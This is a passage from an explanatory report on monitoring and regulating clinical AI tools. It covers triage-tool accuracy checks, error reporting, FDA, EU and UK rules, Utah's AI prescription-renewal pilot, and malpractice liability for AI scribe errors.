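The easiest measures to monitor are those the software records automatically. For the message tool, these include the number of flags, how long nurses take to respond, how often they change the rating, and how often the system fails. A change in the messages themselves, such as more of them in Spanish, is an early warning that earlier measurements of accuracy may no longer apply.

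Missed emergencies are much harder to count. Suppose the tool flags 400 of the month's 10,000 messages, including 85 of the 100 dangerous ones. Nurses read the flagged messages quickly, so the clinics soon learn that 21% of flags are correct. The other 15 dangerous messages are scattered among the 9,600 labelled routine. Nurses will notice some of them further down the queue, but the label may lead them to overlook others. A doctor who reread a random 500 of the 9,600 would, on average, find fewer than one of the 15. It would be more efficient to start with patients who went to an emergency department soon after writing and check how the tool had rated their messages.

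Feedback buttons are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM built into the record system of an academic medical centre. Users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Junior doctors used the system often but rarely rated it, while nurses gave feedback more readily. A thumbs down can also mean that a correct answer was too long. Still, a simple model trained on the ratings predicted which answers users would reject before the LLM had written them (AUC 0.72), and could direct extra checks to those questions.

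Clinics should decide before launch what would make them investigate or pause the tool. If it normally flags about 100 of 2,500 messages a week, chance alone would rarely take that number below 70 or above 130. A count outside that range should prompt an investigation, though the cause may be a flu outbreak rather than a fault. A serious miss that staff trace to the tool, such as labelling a message about stroke symptoms as routine, could justify pausing it at once. Pausing is risky if nurses depend on the sorted queue, so they need to practise working without it.

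### When an update arrives

An update can make earlier test results no longer apply, even if the new version scores higher. Suppose the old version caught 85 of 100 dangerous messages in a test set and the new one catches 90. The new version may have caught all 15 that the old one missed but missed 10 that the old one caught. If those 10 are all about pregnancy, the update has made the tool more dangerous for one group of patients.

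Clinics can look for this by running both versions on a private set of their own past messages. They should then read every case where the two disagree. A short period of silent running would show whether the new version flags many more messages than the old one. If it does, an earlier randomised trial may no longer be a good guide, because nurses who responded to 100 flags a week may start to ignore 200. The same tests are worth repeating when the developer changes the model's instructions, even if the model stays the same.

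### Reporting what goes wrong

Collecting reports from many hospitals can reveal a pattern in rare faults that a single hospital may see once and dismiss as bad luck. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, has run a reporting network for medical devices since 1972 and extended it to AI in August 2026. Health workers can report, free and in confidence, any error to which AI may have contributed, including mistakes they caught in time. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider danger, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

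Such a scheme depends on people noticing errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Of all respondents, 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small, and people who had seen problems may have been more likely to answer, but it is worrying that so many were unsure.

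Voluntary reports also cannot show how often errors happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported or how many times people used the tool safely. For an LLM, a report should include the exact input, the output and the model version, since asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

ECRI also has a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that it was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. He also urged hospitals to settle, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. As Health Data Management points out, someone has to be able to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit and decide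 when it is safe to switch back on.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it, but often not all of it. In a 2024 national survey of these hospitals, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after launch. The shares that did so for all or most of their models were 71%, 57% and 58%. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check for accuracy and bias.

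A newer survey, published in August 2026 by UPMC (2026), a large hospital group based in Pittsburgh, found that 92% of health systems evaluated AI from outside suppliers before using it. Their methods ranged from formal testing to informal trials, and only 44% had a dedicated system for testing. UPMC has its own testing platform, so it has an interest in drawing attention to that gap.

Proper local testing may be impossible for a small clinic. Doctors at the clinics in the example would have to read and label a full month's 10,000 messages to find 100 dangerous ones. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A clinic with 500 messages a month would need 20 months to collect 100 dangerous messages, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Small clinics would do better to pool their messages and test each new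 version together.

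## Who approves medical AI, and who answers for its errors?

In the United States, a regulator has usually checked software that reads scans, but usually has not checked AI scribes, chatbots and many programs that advise doctors. Small clinics can rarely test an AI tool properly themselves, so they may assume that a regulator has already done so.

### What makes software a medical device?

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from what the company claims and what the product does. The same LLM can therefore be part of a medical device in one product and not need FDA review in another.

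Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The training provider CITI Program lists four tests the software must pass. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing, and it must work from medical information, such as the patient's record and published guidelines. It must also support the clinician's decision rather than drive it, and let the clinician see the reasons for a recommendation.

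| Tool | Does it normally need FDA review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks possible tumours on a mammogram | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Adviser that suggests drugs to a doctor and cites the guideline | No | The doctor can check its reasons |
| AI scribe that only drafts the note | No | It documents care without recommending any |
| Sleep or exercise app | No | It is a low-risk wellness product |
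| Chatbot sold to patients to diagnose their symptoms | Yes | The exemption covers only advice to clinicians |
| General chatbot that people also ask about symptoms | No | Its maker does not claim that it diagnoses |

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. Under the earlier guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation counted as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

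Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports no fundamental shift, because most existing policies remain. Both are partly right, because the FDA cannot rewrite the four tests in the statute but can decide how strictly to apply them.

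The exemption relies on clinicians to check advice when they can see the reasons for it, but many clinicians in the experiments on automation bias did not.

The FDA updated its policy on wellness products the same day. It still leaves low-risk products alone, but a company can lose that freedom if it mentions a disease or suggests using the product for medical decisions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

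General chatbots are the largest gap. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software for patients can still be a device. But OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and the law gives more weight to a maker's stated purpose than to what millions of people do with the product. An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

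### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI terms. None of the listed devices used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

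Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a process called 510(k). FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 that had done so among the 1,247 devices then listed, or 96%. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective.

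Companies seeking FDA clearance for software that reads medical images usually test it on past scans with known diagnoses, and sometimes also study how well doctors read scans with its help. The FDA rarely asks for a randomised trial or for proof that patients live longer, so the Swedish breast-screening trial went far beyond what US clearance requires. An audit of 691 devices, described by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete public reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes.

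Comparing each product with an earlier one can also let standards slip. Suppose a new program finds 2 percentage points fewer cancers than its predecessor, and the FDA accepts the difference as too small to matter. If each of the next four programs is also 2 points worse than the one before it, the last will find 10 points fewer than the original. Newer AI is usually more accurate, so this may seldom happen, but a regulator would have to look beyond the latest comparison to notice it.

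### Approving updates in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply again. Because AI changes often, the FDA now lets companies include a plan for future updates in their application, and it issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. A plan lists the permitted changes, the tests each new version must pass and the likely effects on patients.

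For example, a company might get permission to retrain its mammogram software on images from a new scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test images. It could not use the same plan to start reading chest X-rays. The choice of test matters because an update can improve results for some cancers and not others. One update to a mammography program improved its scores on cancers found at screening but not on interval cancers, and testing only the first kind would not have shown this.

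LLMs fit this system poorly because they can answer an almost unlimited range of questions, and because a company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on LLM-based medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the discussion paper includes 26 questions, one of which is whether to assess a device by its competencies, somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The FDA paper also considers master files, which would let an LLM's developer give the agency confidential details without revealing them to the device maker.

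The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It changes no rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over software that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

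According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should write specific rules for AI that academic hospitals build for their own use. He thinks the rules for commercial devices do not suit these tools, but that they should still be regulated.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law requires review of more software than US law does. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body. The EU has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so the drug adviser in the table would probably need a certificate in Germany but no clearance in the United States.

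For "high-risk" systems, the EU's AI Act adds duties such as managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping automatic logs and providing for human oversight. These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them were in force by 29 July 2026.

| Type of AI | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
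| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Device law still applies during the delay, so Europe's AI devices will continue to be reviewed. Duties under the two laws may also overlap less in future. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendments allow limits on AI Act duties where they duplicate product law. A more radical proposal, to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules altogether, was still under negotiation in spring 2026, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*.

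The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies device rules from 2002. These rules put much software in the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The UK is still stricter than the United States in some ways. For example, NHS England advised hospitals in April 2025 that scribes using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as medical devices. In September 2025, the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI.

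### Utah's AI prescriptions

In the United States, the FDA regulates products, while the states license doctors and decide who may prescribe. An AI that renews prescriptions could fall under both federal and state authority. The company Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether it had sought the FDA's permission.

Utah has let Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions in a pilot program since January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances, and it cannot start a new treatment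 or change an existing one.

KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* says the pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the doctor can review renewals afterwards, and in the third, a doctor reviews only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in the first phase in August 2026. The agreement's initial 12 months ended on 24 October. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether Utah granted it.

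In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to check agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second doctor reviewed only those the first had disagreed with, and Doctronic reports that at least one doctor approved 97%. This method favors the AI, because the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, though Utah has started an independent evaluation.

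If the remaining 3% were typical, the AI working alone would issue about 30 renewals per 1,000 that neither doctor would have approved based on the information the AI had collected. Many of these might be harmless. In the pilot's early reports, no disagreement between the AI and a doctor carried more than "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit.

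The planned safety check will also miss uncommon errors. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can handle that class alone (Medical Economics, 2026). Even if all 250 were safe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could be as high as about 1.2%.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026. They had learned of it only after it began. The board's head, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' health has often changed when he sees them after six months, and that a blood thinner can become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer. Utah kept the pilot running but removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list and set up a working group with the board. The state was considering about 40 more pilot proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

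Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Since 2025, by contrast, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional reviewed it. Several states have also restricted therapy chatbots.

### A missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The AI scribe leaves this out of the note, and the doctor signs it. Six months later, a second doctor at the same hospital reads the note and prescribes a form of penicillin. The patient has a severe allergic reaction and suffers lasting brain damage.

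To win a negligence claim in the United States, she generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. The most obvious defendant is the doctor who signed the note. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that the signer is liable in nearly every scenario, because the signer vouches for its contents. Clicking a button marked "reviewed" is weak evidence that the doctor read the note. The doctor's lawyers might reply that the second doctor should have asked about allergies before prescribing.

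The hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. It might also be at fault itself, for example if it knew that the AI scribe often omitted allergies and it did not warn staff. Many US doctors are not hospital employees, which makes a claim against the hospital harder.

The developer could be liable for selling a defective product or failing to warn of a known fault. But US courts have not always treated software as a product, and the developer will argue that it sold only a drafting tool and told doctors to check every note. FDA clearance through 510(k) generally would not block a liability claim, and most AI scribes have no clearance.

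Contracts then affect who ends up paying. Suppose a jury awards the patient $1 million and puts 60% of the blame on the hospital and its doctors and 40% on the developer. The patient never signed the hospital's contract with the developer, so it does not limit what she can claim. But if the hospital agreed to cover the developer's legal losses, it will pay the other $400,000. If the contract instead caps what the hospital can recover from the developer at $100,000, and the patient sues only the hospital, the hospital could end up paying $900,000.

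The patient must first prove that she mentioned the allergy. To protect privacy, hospitals often delete the recording soon after the doctor signs the note. Without the recording, she has only her memory to set against the signed note. If nobody kept the AI's first draft, she also cannot show whether the scribe omitted the allergy or the doctor deleted it. Retesting the scribe may not help, because the developer has probably updated the model since the visit.

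European patients should soon find it easier to sue developers. A new EU directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective.

No malpractice case over an AI scribe's error was publicly known as of September 2026 (Brady, 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*). Some claims may have been settled privately, and others may never start because the patient does not know that software wrote the note. The lawsuits so far concern consent. Shryock reports that patients have filed proposed class actions against three Californian health systems, Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, alleging that an AI scribe recorded their visits without permission.

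### Whom would a jury blame?

An AI adviser creates a different risk for the doctor, because its advice may later serve as evidence. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. US adults read about a radiologist who was sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the researchers varied what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

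| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, since those differences could be due to chance. Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI was right, but information about the AI's errors reduced this effect. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

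Real jurors hear from experts and argue with one another, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. Participants also judged only the radiologist, so the study cannot show how people would divide the blame with a hospital or developer. But doctors who fear a verdict against them may order a scan whenever the AI flags something, even if they think the AI is wrong.

### Do light rules help patients?

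The argument for light rules is strongest where patients now get little care. Doctronic said in its application that at least part of all but five Utah counties is short of primary care doctors. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed, and that trouble getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. These figures come from the company, and easier renewals would not help someone who cannot afford the drug. But a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available is also harmed.

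Business groups add that uncertainty deters investment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among others, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are either too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools. It is therefore not arguing for no rules at all.

When rules are light, someone other than the regulator has to find the faults. Hospitals can do some of this, but small ones lack the data, and doctors with full clinics don't have time to investigate a model. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for review when patients cannot prove what the software did. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch, and that officials were mostly taking the company's word.

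Earlier access is easier to justify if the developer must keep records, report harm and can still face legal claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports, including any harm the company learns of, and preserves injured patients' right to sue, but it is less clear about who would be responsible. Michelle Mello of Stanford called the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget, and Utah has since had the terms revised to clarify liability. Officials still scrutinize Doctronic's prescription renewals more closely than the advice general chatbots give to far more people.
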